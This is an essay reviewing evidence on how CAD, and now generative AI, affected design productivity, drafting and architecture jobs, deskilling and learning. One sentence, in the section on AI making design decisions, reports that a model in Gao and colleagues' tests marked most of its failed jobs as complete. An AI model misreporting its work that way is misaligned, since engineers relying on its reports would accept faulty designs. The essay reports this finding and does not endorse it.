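*Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (Stewart, Anise and colleagues, 2026) reports the most careful recent measurement, though it covers the design of apps rather than buildings or machines. The researchers all work for the design software company Figma. They asked 50 product designers and 50 product managers to make three changes to a social media app. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use Figma Make, the company's tool for producing designs from written requests. An outside research firm ran the sessions and stopped the clock only when the result matched a target picture, so the times include fixing the AI's mistakes.

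People with the AI tool needed about 20 percent less time on average across the three tasks, a ratio of 1.25:1. Over the three tasks together, product managers saved 35 percent and professional designers saved 17 percent. The designers' saving was barely statistically significant, and in another version of the analysis it could easily have been due to chance. They showed a clear gain only on the hardest task, making a comment panel open when the user clicked an icon.

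This is far below CAD's 3:1, but Kaplinski's firms had months to learn, while these participants had five minutes to read an introduction, although most of the designers had used Figma's AI features before. The participants also copied a finished design, so they didn't have to decide what to make or deal with a client who changed the brief. The times cover only people who finished, so they don't reflect that the tool helped many more product managers finish the hardest task.

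Stewart and colleagues also mention trials in which programmers took anywhere from 55 percent less time with 2023 tools to 19 percent more time with 2025 tools. Those tools are old now, but the trials show how much the effect on speed can depend on the people and the task.

*Model-Driven Discipline for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) reports a much larger time saving in engineering. Participants made formal models of how a vehicle's control system should behave, once by hand and once with AI agents. The work took 278 to 510 minutes by hand and 20 to 42 minutes with the agents, including time for checking and light editing. Working with the agents was about 12 times faster and at least as accurate. However, the study had very few participants, the researchers were testing their own system, and the AI started from an existing set of requirements. We can therefore infer little from this result about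 how long a whole engineering project would take.

AI has been timed on CAD work, but there are few times for people doing the same work. In *Assessing the CAD Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models*, Zou, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra tasks from real engineering practice. The model took an average of 42 minutes to model simple parts and assemblies from written descriptions, and about 98 minutes for complex ones. One case took more than three hours. The university team did not time an engineer on the same tasks, so we can't calculate a productivity ratio from these figures.

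An engineer can do something else while the AI works, so the firm's saving depends mostly on how long the engineer takes to write the request and to check and repair the result. Repairs could take a while, since only 4 of the 11 editable models that Zou and colleagues requested were valid and stayed correct after each of ten changes to their dimensions. These failures matter because CAD saved the most time on modifications.

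On small tasks, agents can also be slower than people. For each of six tasks, Dong and colleagues compared recordings of people using FreeCAD with the fastest successful run by their mostly older, screen-only agents. The people took 34 to 147 seconds, and the agents took 83 to 215.

Faster drawing also does not reduce the time spent on testing. In *Can It Actually Work?* (2026), AI agents designed mechanisms in CAD, and simulations and cost checks took about 75 to 85 percent of their software tools' running time. Even if the rest were instant, running time would fall by at most a quarter.

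Architects report that AI saves them time, but they mostly have not measured how much. *RIBA AI Report 2026 charts the growing role of artificial intelligence* (Croft and Benz, 2026) summarises a survey by the Royal Institute of British Architects. Of the respondents who used AI, 73 percent said it had improved productivity, and 17 percent agreed that it had made their designs better. This evidence does not come from vendors but, like some of Kaplinski's, it rests on people's impressions.

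The survey suggests that architects use AI for a wide range of tasks. Among AI users, 56 percent used it for early pictures of a design, 40 percent for checking rules and standards, 32 percent for running the practice, and 24 percent for specifications or technical design. These are shares of users, not of working hours, so they don't give a value for *s*.

Experiments in architecture do not necessarily measure how much time AI saves. In *Generative AI Assisted Workflows in Architectural Conceptual Design* (2026), participants revised a building concept with either an image generator or a library of existing projects. They all had the same fixed amount of time, so the experiment could compare their designs but not how long the work took. A useful comparison with CAD's 3:1 ratio would time architects on a whole job, with and without AI, until another architect approved the drawings.

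## What happened to jobs for drafters, architects and engineers?

The United States had about 302,000 drafters in 1982 and about 180,000 in 2025, a fall of 40 percent. Meanwhile, the number of architects grew by almost half, and the number of engineers also grew. CAD was probably the largest cause of the fall in drafting jobs, but drafting lost work for other reasons too, and most of the fall came later than some people in the trade remember.

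### Two official counts

The US government counts workers in two ways. One is a survey of households, in which people describe their own jobs. *Employed persons 16 years and older, by detailed occupation* gives its results up to 2001, in thousands of people:

| Year | Drafters | Architects | Engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 | 273 | 103 | 1,572 |
| 1985 | 297 | 130 | 1,683 |
| 1989 | 296 | 157 | 1,823 |
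| 1993 | 246 | 122 | 1,715 |
| 1997 | 222 | 169 | 2,036 |
| 2001 | 220 | 214 | 2,122 |

Between 1983 and 2001 the number of drafters fell by 19 percent. The number of engineers rose by 35 percent, about as fast as employment in general, and the number of architects doubled. The number of electrical and electronic technicians, who assist engineers as drafters do, rose from 260,000 to 475,000.

The number of drafters was still rising in the early 1980s. Most of the decline came between 1989 and 1997. By then, personal computers were bringing CAD to offices that could not have afforded a turnkey system.

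The Bureau of Labor Statistics compiles the other count, which is of jobs, for its employment projections. It relies mainly on a survey of employers and, according to its notes, adds self-employed people from the household survey. *Occupational employment projections through 1995* (Silvestri, Lukasiewicz and Einstein, 1983) gives the figures for 1979 and 1982. Most of the later figures come from the Bureau's careers handbook, including the newest, in *Drafters*. *Drafting Technology*, a course catalogue from Athens Technical College, reprints several of the figures in between.

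| Year | Jobs for drafters |
|---|---|
| 1979 | 307,000 |
| 1982 | 302,000 |
| 2002 | 216,000 |
| 2006 | 253,000 |
| 2008 | 251,900 |
| 2012 | 199,800 |
| 2019 | 200,900 |
| 2024 | 192,100 |
| 2025 | 180,200 |

These figures are not fully comparable because the Bureau changed its list of occupations between 1982 and 2002 and has revised it since. In 2002 it divided all drafters into three types, but by 2008 the same three types made up only 91 percent of the total, so the later counts seem to include people whom the earlier one left out. That may explain part of the odd rise between 2002 and 2006.

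In the household survey, by contrast, the number of full-time drafters fell from 206,000 to 154,000 over those four years, according to *Employed full time*, a series in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database. That series is also erratic, jumping from 93,000 in 2016 to 122,000 in 2017, so changes over a few years mean little in either count. Both counts decline over longer periods, and the number of full-time drafters fell from 185,000 in 2000 to 104,000 in 2019.

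For architects, mixing the two counts would be badly misleading. The household survey found 214,000 architects in 2001, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Architects* gives 123,600 jobs in 2024. Much of that gap probably comes from the difference in method, because the household figure was already well above the Bureau's in the early 1980s. Today's figures also measure different things. According to Architectural Record, the Bureau counts jobs, the registration boards count about 116,000 licensed architects, and the AIA estimates 120,000 to 130,000 architectural staff in private practice.

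The number of architect jobs rose from 84,000 in 1982 to 123,600 in 2024. Over the same period, the number of drafters per architect fell from 3.6 to about 1.6, although many of those drafters worked for engineers.

### Mechanical drafters lost the most

The table compares the main types of drafter. The 2008 job figures are approximate because they come from rounded percentages. The pay figures are medians, not adjusted for inflation, and the 2002 pay figures come from an older edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics handbook.

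| Type of drafter | Jobs, 2008 | Jobs, 2025 | Change | Pay, 2002 | Pay, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architectural and civil | 118,000 | 104,100 | −12% | $37,330 | $66,150 |
| Mechanical | 78,000 | 42,100 | −46% | $40,730 | $71,550 |
| Electrical and electronics | 33,000 | 18,900 | −42% | $41,090 | $76,870 |

The number of architectural and civil drafters has fallen surprisingly little since 2002, when they held about half of the 216,000 drafting jobs, or roughly 108,000.

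The Bureau's explanation is that CAD and BIM let engineers and architects do many of the tasks that drafters used to do, and that architectural and civil drafters are more involved in early design. Parametric modelling probably matters too. An engineer who models a machine part can produce the drawings with little extra work, and can sometimes send the model straight to a machine tool. Builders, however, still work from large sets of drawings, which somebody has to prepare for each new site.

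Pay roughly kept up with inflation. Median pay in the table rose by 76 to 87 percent, while US consumer prices rose by a little under 80 percent. In May 2025 the median drafter earned $68,090, compared with $99,280 for architects, $104,110 for mechanical engineers and $50,980 for all workers.

Steady median pay doesn't prove that CAD had no effect on drafters' pay. The 2004 handbook predicted that CAD would reduce demand mainly for less skilled drafters. If the lowest-paid drafters left first, the median would rise without anybody getting a raise, so a steady median could hide a pay cut for those who stayed.

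### Halved drawing rooms

One firm in Kaplinski's study had displaced 25 percent of its drafters. It cut its design and drafting staff by another 15 percent once it could reuse designs stored in the computer. Another large firm expected CAD to displace about two-thirds of its drafters before 1985. Other firms kept their staff and produced more drawings.

Contract drafters seem to have lost work first. They cost about twice as much as permanent staff, so a firm with a new CAD system could save money by not calling them in, without dismissing anyone. Kaplinski thought most of the displacement up to then had taken this form. But in 2004 the Bureau expected a growing number of drafters to find temporary or contract jobs.

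Schultz (2021), a machinery designer who started out in Milwaukee, remembers a much more sudden change. He writes in *New Tools, Same Challenges* that drawing rooms lost half or more of their seats within five years, probably between 1980 and 1985. Many good draftsmen lost their jobs, while designers stayed in demand.

Schultz's account can't describe the whole country. The household survey found more drafters in 1985 than in 1983, and CAD had reached less than 5 percent of American industry in 1980. But he may well be right about the machine makers he knew. Drafters who lost jobs there could have found work in another industry or city, which would hardly have changed the national total. Many firms also ran their terminals for two shifts, so half as many seats could serve a similar number of drafters. The second shift can't be the whole explanation, since Schultz remembers people out of work.

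### Was it really CAD?

The decline of American manufacturing contributed to the loss of drafting jobs, but it can't be the main cause, at least since 2008. By a rough estimate from the Bureau's figures, manufacturers went from about 60,000 drafters in 2008 (24 percent of all drafters) to 38,000 in 2025 (21 percent). That drop accounts for roughly a third of all the drafting jobs lost between those years. Architecture and engineering firms lost about 43,000, nearly twice as many as manufacturers.

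Building slumps explain some of the timing of drafters' job losses. Jobs in architectural services fell from 159,800 in 1990 to 142,600 in 1992, according to FRED, and drafters lost jobs in the same years. But architectural services recovered to 189,000 jobs by 1998, while there were fewer drafters in 1997 than in 1993, according to the household survey. If the slump had been the only cause, drafting jobs should have recovered too.

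Something similar happened after the financial crisis. The architecture industry went from 214,100 jobs at its peak in 2007 to 165,000 in 2014 (Architect, 2015). Drafters lost about 52,000 jobs between 2008 and 2012 and had regained only about 1,000 of them by 2019. One plausible reading is that firms let drafters go in a slump and then found that, with CAD, they could manage without them.

Offshoring is harder to assess. The careers guide Vault mentions firms that send construction documents and basic design work abroad, and predicts that this will hurt interns and junior architects most because they usually do that work, but it gives no numbers. Offshoring is also partly tied to CAD, since using a drawing office in another country is far more practical when the drawings are files.

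CAD led architects to do more of their own drafting, so the drafting jobs lost that way are part of CAD's effect. The Bureau noted in 2004 that drafters were also increasingly taking on work that engineers and architects had done. A drafter who moved up to become a "designer" would drop out of the count of drafters without losing a job. So the 40 percent fall probably overstates how many people CAD pushed out of this kind of work, though nobody seems to have measured by how much.

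### When does faster work cut jobs?

Faster drafting reduces the hours each drawing takes, but it also makes drawings cheaper, so clients may order more. The effect on total drafting hours depends on how strongly clients respond to the price, which economists call the elasticity of demand (*e*).

Suppose drafting becomes *k* times as fast and the price of a drawing falls in proportion, to 1/*k* of what it was. If the elasticity is constant, clients order *k*^*e* times as many drawings. Each takes 1/*k* of the old hours, so total hours become

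*k*^*e* × 1/*k* = *k*^(*e* − 1)

times what they were. For CAD's typical ratio of 3:1, the formula gives:

| Elasticity (*e*) | Drawings ordered | Change in hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The same number | −67% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 times as many | −42% |
| 1 | 3 times as many | None |
| 1.5 | 5.2 times as many | +73% |

The formula assumes that labour time determines the whole price and that firms pass on everything they save. It also assumes that clients respond in the same way to small and large price cuts, that drafters do all the extra work, and that nothing else in the economy changes.

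The assumption about price is the weakest for drafting, because hardly anyone buys a drawing for its own sake. They buy a machine or a building, and the drawings are a small part of what it costs. Kaplinski puts the cost of design, including drafting, at about 15 percent of a product's total cost. Let *w* be drafting's share of the total cost. The price of the product then falls only to 1 − *w* + *w*/*k*, and total drafting hours become

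(1 − *w* + *w*/*k*)^(−*e*) / *k*

times what they were. With *w* = 0.15 and *k* = 3, the product gets 10 percent cheaper. Even if *e* is 1.5, sales rise by only 17 percent, and drafting hours fall by 61 percent. Drafters would keep all their hours only if *e* were above 10, which is far outside what one would expect for buildings or machines. The real figures would be worse for drafters, since they do only part of the design work.

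The calculation assumes a fixed number of drawings per product, so drafters could avoid the job losses only if that number rose. CAD made it easier to revise a drawing again or add another sheet, and the firms Kaplinski studied chose to produce more drawings rather than cut staff.

Drafting employment fits the pessimistic version of the formula rather well. Total US employment grew by 67 percent between 1982 and 2024. If drafting had grown at the same rate, there would have been about 506,000 drafters in 2024. The actual number was 62 percent lower, close to what a 3:1 ratio would produce if demand barely responded. The match is partly luck, since CAD kept improving after Kaplinski's study and other factors also affected drafting jobs. Still, it suggests that the extra drawings fell far short of offsetting the time saved.

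For AI, Stewart and colleagues measured a ratio of 1.25:1 in app design. With that ratio, the simple formula gives 11 percent fewer hours if *e* is 0.5 and 12 percent more if it is 1.5. But firms may not pass on the savings in lower prices. Genre and Parpais, at the Banque de France, report on a survey of some 7,000 French firms in early 2026. The firms expected AI to make them more productive over the next three years and to reduce employment moderately, but they did not expect their selling prices to fall significantly. If prices stay the same, clients have no reason to order more, and a ratio of 1.25:1 means 20 percent fewer hours for the same work. These firms come from many industries, so design practices could behave differently.

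An architect's fee is also only part of what a building costs, so cheaper design would do little to increase construction. It might, however, bring in clients who would otherwise have managed without an architect.

### Young workers and AI

The best-known evidence on AI and jobs comes from ADP, a payroll company whose records cover millions of American workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used these records to follow employment up to June 2026. They found no sign that AI was displacing workers across the economy as a whole. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

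The 19 percent gap compares employment in the exposed jobs with employment in the less exposed ones, so employment in the exposed jobs may not have fallen by 19 percent. For example, if employment in the less exposed jobs had grown by 10 percent, employment in the exposed ones would have shrunk by about 11 percent.

The gap for young workers has grown faster than drafting jobs declined during the adoption of CAD. It has grown by almost 6 percent a year since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, whereas drafters' share of US employment fell by 40 percent between 1983 and 2001, or nearly 3 percent a year. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a firm that stops hiring has fewer 23-year-olds almost at once, while an occupation with workers of all ages shrinks slowly.

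Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates for the original result of August 2025, although Brynjolfsson and colleagues had tried to control for other economic shocks. The gap has since widened steadily. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, mentions other studies with similar findings for young workers in the US and Britain. These studies date the effect from 2022, but ChatGPT was available for only the last month of that year, so some other cause was probably at work at the start.

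The French statistics office, INSEE (2026), reports a pattern in computer programming that is closer to the history of drafting. Employment has fallen over the past two years in both France and the United States, while the industry's output has risen. INSEE thinks this is likely to affect young people entering the labour market. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) is more cautious, concluding that existing studies can't determine AI's total effect on jobs because too little time has passed and firms' use of AI is still modest.

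There is much less evidence from design offices. Drafting jobs fell by 6 percent between 2024 and 2025, after falling by only 4 percent in the previous five years. The number of mechanical drafters has also been falling faster. O*NET OnLine's *Colorado Employment Trends* puts it at 49,600 nationally in 2022, which implies a fall of about 3 percent a year from 2008 to 2022 and about 5 percent a year since. AI may have contributed, but these are survey estimates over short periods, and in August 2026 the Bureau was still attributing the expected decline in many types of drafting to CAD and BIM.

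For architects, the most useful figure would be the number of graduates firms hire each year. Even that would be hard to interpret, because high interest rates discourage building, and firms with fewer projects hire fewer graduates whether or not they use AI.

### From drafters to interns

When CAD arrived, whether people gained or lost depended mostly on their occupation. In Schultz's account, experienced draftsmen lost their jobs and designers didn't. In the ADP data, outcomes differ by age group within the same occupations, and experience seems to protect people.

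Architecture could easily follow the second pattern. In the United States, a graduate normally has to complete a paid internship of about three years before taking the licensing exam. According to the Bureau, interns prepare drawings and documents, look up building codes and write specifications, and a licensed architect then corrects, finalises and seals the work. Generative AI is already useful for all of these tasks except the drawings, and the architect has to check the work whoever produces it. If AI saves a firm 20 percent of its interns' hours, the easiest way to benefit is to hire four interns next year instead of five. The firm would not have to dismiss anyone, just as firms did not have to when they stopped calling in contract drafters.

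CAD may have made intern architects more vulnerable to AI. As the number of drafters per architect fell, interns took on more of the drawing, and BIM increased this shift. AI therefore now threatens some work in architects' offices that drafters would once have done.

In engineering, drafting was a support occupation but also a way to become a designer. In 1971 the chief draftsman at Falk, a Milwaukee manufacturer, asked Schultz why he wanted to be a draftsman. Schultz said he didn't, but that nobody could become a machinery designer without being a draftsman first, and the chief agreed. So when machine makers got rid of their drafters, they also removed one way of becoming a designer. They could still recruit engineers with degrees, who had learned to design elsewhere. An architecture firm that stops hiring interns has no such alternative, because every American architect has to get that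 experience in somebody's office.

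## Did CAD take skill and control away from the people who used it?

Drafters and architects who kept their jobs could still be worse off if CAD left them with less skilled work or less control over it. In the 1970s and 1980s, critics of CAD predicted this "deskilling" for designers of every kind. In *The Effects of Computer Aided Draughting on Architectural Practice*, Trushell (1988) checked their predictions in two Scottish practices and found longer hours and more stress, but little loss of skill in design itself.

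### The case against CAD

The argument starts with *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) by Harry Braverman, who had worked as a coppersmith and in steel plants. Braverman argued that employers try to separate planning a job from doing it, which gives managers more control and saves wages. Suppose a set of drawings takes ten hours, of which two need a designer at $30 an hour and eight need only somebody at $15. Having the designer do everything costs $300 and splitting the job costs $180, so the employer saves 40 percent even though nobody works any faster.

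Braverman thought engineers were already losing skill and control. When the A. O. Smith Company designed a new car-frame plant in the 1950s, managers rated each engineer's specialty and attitude, divided up the design, and told group leaders not to worry about anyone else's part. Braverman expected computers to take this further, because much of design is looking up standard information and calculating from it. For small electric motors, an engineer could already fill in a form with the required performance, and the computer would choose standard parts and work out the windings. He expected clerks and machine operators to replace many engineers and drafters, while a few people kept the knowledge of how to design.

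The motor program was closer to analysis software than to drafting software, so it is weak evidence about CAD. Braverman also cites figures showing that engineers' pay fell by a third relative to factory workers' pay between 1929 and 1954. That was before CAD, and the economists who calculated the figures attributed the fall to the supply of engineers growing faster than demand.

Mike Cooley, a senior design engineer in aerospace and an active trade unionist (Right Livelihood), made the argument about CAD. In *Human Centred Systems*, Cooley (1987) feared that CAD would bring Taylorism into the design office. Taylorism is Frederick Taylor's system in which managers time each task and tell workers exactly how to do it.

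Cooley worried mainly that computers produce figures faster than designers can judge what they mean, which forces designers to make decisions faster. He mentions that an engineering union found cases in mechanical engineering where the rate of decisions rose by about 1,900 percent. He also cites experiments in which an engineer's efficiency at a screen fell by 30 to 40 percent in the first hour and by 70 to 80 percent in the second.

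Cooley rejected the usual answer that the computer would do the dull parts and leave people the creative ones. He argued that nobody can divide design so neatly, because a designer's judgement depends on when and how the facts come up. For example, an architect drawing a corridor to scale may notice that the room at the end is in the wrong place.

Cooley's best example is HARNESS, a system for designing buildings from a stock of ready-made elements arranged along a route. Architects could choose where the elements went but could not change them, which he compared to playing with Lego. According to second-hand reports from some local authority architects, colleagues who had used such systems for two or three years struggled to find ordinary design jobs because employers thought they had lost their skills.

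### Fourteen predictions, tested in two practices

Trushell was a quantity surveyor (someone who estimates and controls the cost of buildings) and had worked with architects who used CAD. He studied Reiach and Hall in Edinburgh, which installed a CAD system in 1979, and a CAD practice that partners of Baxter Clark and Paul set up in Glasgow in 1982. He then compared his findings with fourteen effects that Cooley expected from CAD.

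| Effect Cooley predicted | Trushell's verdict | Trushell's main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Designers work shifts or overtime to suit the computer | Confirmed | Both practices lengthened the working day |
| Firms organise work around machines, not people | Confirmed | Edinburgh's operators worked apart from their colleagues |
| Standard routines limit creativity | Mixed | One system ruled out some shapes, and the other made hard shapes easier |
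| Measurable qualities override the designer's judgement | Confirmed to a limited extent | Designers had to give up curves that the software could not draw |
| Designers feel estranged from their work | Denied | He found no sign of it |
| Design loses touch with the real world | Denied | Architects still thought about how builders would use their drawings |
| Skills fragment and designers lose the overall view | Confirmed | CAD specialists missed the rest of an architect's job |
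| Design needs less skill | Largely denied | Architects did most of their designing away from the computer |
| The computer drives up the pace of work | Confirmed | Some operators felt that they had to answer its prompts at once |
| Physical and mental stress increase | Confirmed | Operators faced deadlines, noise, glare and long concentration |
| Designers lose control of their surroundings | Mixed | It depended on how well the firm had planned the room |
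| Jobs become less secure, especially for older men | Denied | No designer reported feeling insecure |
| Knowledge becomes obsolete | Confirmed | Architects felt that skills they weren't using were going out of date |
| Designers become more like factory workers and turn to militant unions | Denied | He found no evidence at all |

In total, seven effects were confirmed, five were denied and two were mixed. Nearly all the confirmed effects came from sitting at the machine and adapting to how it worked. The denied effects mostly concerned how people felt about their work and their position.

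The hours were bad in both practices. Reiach and Hall had one main workstation, so it split the day from 8.30 am to 8.30 pm into six two-hour sessions. The Glasgow practice tried 12-hour days in exchange for a four-day week, but stopped using them routinely because people could not adapt their sleep and senior staff seldom got the promised days off. After one seven-hour session, a Glasgow operator felt too exhausted to drive home.

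People also put pressure on themselves. Users in Edinburgh thought computer time was expensive, so they crammed as much as possible into each session. When they made an entry error, the system bleeped loudly enough for people in the next offices to hear.

Still, Cooley's figures for fatigue look too high for these offices. Some of the Edinburgh staff found one four-hour session more productive than two two-hour sessions, which would be unlikely if they had lost most of their efficiency in the second hour. But fatigue did matter, since the Glasgow practice cut its sessions from three hours to two and a half and its output did not fall.

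### What happened to design skill

CAD left design skill mostly intact because it was used after the main decisions had been made. The Edinburgh architects settled the overall concept before anyone put the building into the computer. They lost practice at drawing by hand, but lettering machines and stick-on details had already made that less of a craft. Most also thought their creativity lay in the building rather than the drawing.

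One architect disagreed, saying that putting pencil to paper "sharpens the design faculties". Drawing by hand had also given people time to notice problems, and some feared they would now rush their designs. Trushell accepted that this had made some design work worse.

Some people's jobs became broader, which is the opposite of the division of labour that Braverman described. On a large project drawn by hand, one technician might deal with all the doors and another with all the partitions. With CAD, Edinburgh's technicians worked on every part of the building. The partner and associates in charge had less coordinating to do, so they went back to designing and drawing.

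The Glasgow architects lost more, because they no longer met clients or visited building sites, and the interviewees admitted that much of an architect's training went unused. Trushell classed this as fragmentation, not deskilling. But if deskilling includes losing control over how one works, the long sessions and narrower jobs count as deskilling, and his phrase "largely denied" is true only of design skill in the narrow sense.

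Later studies of creativity and attitudes support neither Cooley's gloomiest predictions nor the claims used to sell CAD. In *CAD and Creativity*, Lawson (2002) examined whether CAD had made architects more creative and found it "somewhat wanting", though this doesn't mean it made them less creative. Kennedy's (2002) social history of CAD, which draws on designers' own words, describes them as typically keen to take up new tools and adapt them, so they were probably not estranged from their work.

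### How much can two practices tell us?

Trushell's conclusion that CAD had not made jobs less secure is the hardest to accept. Reiach and Hall expected to need 16 to 20 architects and technicians to design a large hospital by hand, but with CAD it used four, plus one or two more at busy times. Baxter Clark and Paul had stopped hiring and was not replacing people who left. The Glasgow interviewees agreed that there would be wholesale redundancies if every practice adopted CAD. Trushell's evidence was that designers did not say they felt insecure and that neither firm had dismissed anyone directly because of the computer. But these designers worked at two of the first Scottish practices to have CAD, so they had less reason to worry than most.

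He also spoke to few people. In Edinburgh he held two long interviews with a partner and an associate, then short ones with seven staff, three of whom did not use the computer. In Glasgow he relied mainly on two associates, who had recommended the system and now ran it. The five partners who owned the new practice refused to be interviewed. He showed people drafts of his findings, and some of them had him change words like "crisis" to "demands".

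His interviews ended in 1984, so they describe expensive shared systems, not the personal computers on which most people later used CAD. He also didn't test anyone's skill before and after they started using it. His study is good evidence of how CAD could feel in its early years, but we can't use its seven out of fourteen to estimate how often Cooley was right.

### Drafting skill and design skill

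The managers Trushell met put little value on drawing skill and more on knowledge of buildings. In Edinburgh, they generally felt that almost anyone could learn to operate the system. In Glasgow, the two associates first thought that technicians should operate the computer while a few highly skilled architects did the designing. At least one changed his mind when clients sent in poor information, because the person at the screen then had to know enough about design to sort it out. Schultz's account of Milwaukee, where draftsmen lost their jobs and designers stayed in demand, suggests that machine makers had similar priorities.

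But the managers probably undervalued skill with CAD. One young graduate in Glasgow quickly became an expert operator and left for a rival practice. Bhavnani and John later found experienced users working by slow methods, which suggests that good drafting still took skill, though of a different kind that managers could easily miss.

Employers also did not always need fewer drafters. Salzman (1989), in *Computer-aided design: limitations in automating design and drafting*, compared the adoption of CAD with the employment of drafters in the aerospace and car industries. Contrary to many forecasts, industries that adopted more CAD employed more drafters. A growing industry might buy computers and hire drafters at the same time, so this doesn't prove that CAD created the jobs. But it fits the national figures, in which drafting employment fell sharply only after 1989. During that decline, Giordano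 (1992), in *Automation and the Design Process*, still expected that automation might change drafting and design more than any other work.

Salzman also studied printed circuit board designers, whose software automated part of the design itself. He argued that firms face a trade-off between automating design and inventing new products. A program applies rules written for products that were already understood, and those rules may not suit the next product or a changed market. HARNESS had this problem because architects could not get a new kind of room from its stock of elements. So a firm that wanted original designs had a commercial reason to keep skilled designers.

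### Was it the managers or the software?

A common reply to Braverman and Cooley is that managers decide how a technology affects work. McLoughlin (1990), in *Management, Work Organisation and Cad*, used case studies to argue that many of the disappointments with CAD in the 1980s came from neglecting how people's work was organised. Catherine O'Connell and Christopher Spencer did case studies of architectural practices when 3D colour graphics were new to the profession, and found that the practices differed considerably in what they allowed CAD to do. Trushell chose to interview managers because he already believed that they decide a technology's effects, so his study is not an independent test of that view.

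Braverman and Cooley would have agreed with much of this reply. Braverman blamed the way employers use machinery, not the machinery. Cooley described a machine tool that a skilled worker could program by moving a joystick and watching the cut on a screen, so the work still depended on the worker's judgement. But they disagreed with their critics about what employers would choose. Braverman thought competition and the wish for control would push employers towards deskilling, while his critics pointed out that a firm can also make money by giving skilled people more freedom.

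Comparing the two practices Trushell describes shows that the noise and isolation came from managers' decisions rather than from CAD itself. Reiach and Hall put its operators in a basement with a noisy plotter, while the Glasgow practice gave the plotter its own room and kept the team together.

The limits on creativity came from the software. The Edinburgh system could not draw skewed grids and turned curves into short straight lines. Glasgow's system drew both well, and its users felt freer than they had with a pencil. Managers still had some influence, because they chose which system to buy. The Edinburgh system had failed when the Glasgow team tried it on one of its own complicated buildings.

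The long hours had more to do with the price of the systems, which cost £90,000 and £150,000. Both practices extended the working day, although they had different managers and software. Trushell argued that this made no sense because the money was already spent, however many hours people worked. He was right about the accounting, but in a practice with one workstation and a hospital to draw, people still had to take turns using it. Once each designer had a personal computer, this reason for shift work largely disappeared.

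So managers had choices, but expensive equipment and limited software narrowed them. These managers also probably did not want to deskill anyone. Both practices mainly wanted better drawings and the capacity to take on more work, and Reiach and Hall hoped to avoid hiring and firing. But Reiach and Hall also wanted easier control over large teams, and it got this because everyone now had to work from the same model. Two partnerships of architects are also a poor test of Braverman's theory, since he was writing mainly about large corporations.

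### When AI makes the design decisions

Trushell's most reassuring finding is that CAD did not reduce architects' design skill. They kept it because they designed first and used the computer afterwards. Of Trushell's findings, this one applies least to generative AI, which can propose the layout itself. An architect who requests a layout with a one-sentence prompt leaves most of the decisions to the model.

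Cooley, drawing on the control engineer Howard Rosenbrock, distinguished between software that gives designers better information and lets them judge it, and software that absorbs their knowledge and leaves the user a series of simple choices. FLOORA, Autodesk's layout model, is closer to the second kind. It learned from architects' corrections and preferences, and can apply some of what they know without them. Anand and colleagues' code-checking programs rely on an expert's knowledge in a similar way. Both projects needed skilled people to teach the software, but its users may need less skill. Braverman's electric-motor program worked this way too, though AI can do the same for much less standardised work.

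The professional's knowledge still has value. Jiang and colleagues' agents did much better once engineers had clarified their requests, so the engineers had to know which goals and limits mattered. Their work moved from producing the answer to specifying and checking it.

Checking is a problem because it requires the same knowledge as designing. One leading model in Gao and colleagues' tests marked most of its failed jobs as complete, so an engineer who trusted it would have accepted them. Trushell's architects already felt they were losing skills they weren't using, and he recommended periodically returning CAD operators to ordinary practice. An architect who stopped planning layouts might, after some years, find it harder to spot mistakes in them.

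Cooley's worry about pace also applies to AI, but the pressure would come from the volume of output rather than from having to book two-hour sessions. A model can produce layouts much faster than an architect can judge them. If a proper check takes 15 minutes, checking 40 layouts takes ten hours. The AIA advises that a licensed architect should independently verify the final work, but this protects the architect's control only if the firm allows time for it.

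Whether firms will allow the time depends on why they adopt AI. Monthly Review's *Braverman, Monopoly Capital, and AI* quotes the economist Paul Sweezy's view that the purpose of automation is to cut costs, which it always does "by saving labor". Trushell's practices had other aims as well, and a firm could use AI to consider more options with the same staff. But in the RIBA survey, far more architects who used AI reported better productivity than better designs, which suggests that most of them so far value it for saving time.

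These studies of AI lasted hours or relied on people's impressions, so they can't show whether professionals lose skill over years of working with AI. The architects had used HARNESS for two or three years before employers turned them away. A practice that wants to detect any loss of skill sooner could ask its architects to plan a building without AI every few months and compare the results with their earlier work.

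## How do designers learn when software does the drawing?

An architect who lets AI plan layouts may slowly lose that skill, but a beginner still has to learn it. Beginners in architecture and engineering used to learn much of it by drafting. With CAD, they stopped drawing by hand but still made the drawings themselves. Generative AI may take over that work too, and in some experiments in other fields, beginners did better work with AI without learning more.

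### What beginners learned at the drawing board

Suppose a junior in an architect's office has to draw how a window sits in a brick wall, at a fifth of its real size. The window was only a few lines on the floor plan, but now the junior has to decide how far the sill sticks out, what holds the frame and where the waterproof layer goes. The junior copies a detail from an earlier job and finds that the new frame is too thick for it. A senior architect notes in red that rain would run back under the sill, and the junior draws the detail again.

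The junior has learned a construction detail, has a better idea of how much 20 millimetres matters in a wall, and understands more clearly that somebody will have to build whatever a line shows. Very little of this is drawing skill, the ability to produce even lines and neat lettering without smudges. CAD made most of that skill unnecessary, but architects still need to know how windows keep out rain.

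Some drafting taught much less, because a beginner could trace someone else's sheet without understanding it. In the example, much of the lesson comes from the senior's corrections.

Ullman, Wood and Craig (1990), in *The Importance of Drawing in the Mechanical Design Process*, studied what drawing does for people who can already design. They gave each of five mechanical engineers one of two problems, such as designing a holder and contacts for three batteries in a computer. They filmed each engineer thinking aloud for 6 to 10 hours, then classified all 363 marks the engineers made on paper in 174 minutes of the recordings.

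Of these marks, 72 percent were drawing, 14 percent were dimensions, and the rest were text and calculations. While the engineers looked for a concept, they drew everything freehand. When they worked out the layout and details, about half of their drawing was still sketching.

They also solved problems by sketching. Of the 15 marks that corrected a fault in the design, 14 were sketches and one was a calculation. One engineer redrew a battery contact, saw that it would now hit a wall she had added since the last sketch, and angled the contact upwards. Drawing with instruments also involved decisions, since 61 of the 88 marks made that way added something new to the design. A junior who takes over such a drawing probably has to make some of these decisions.

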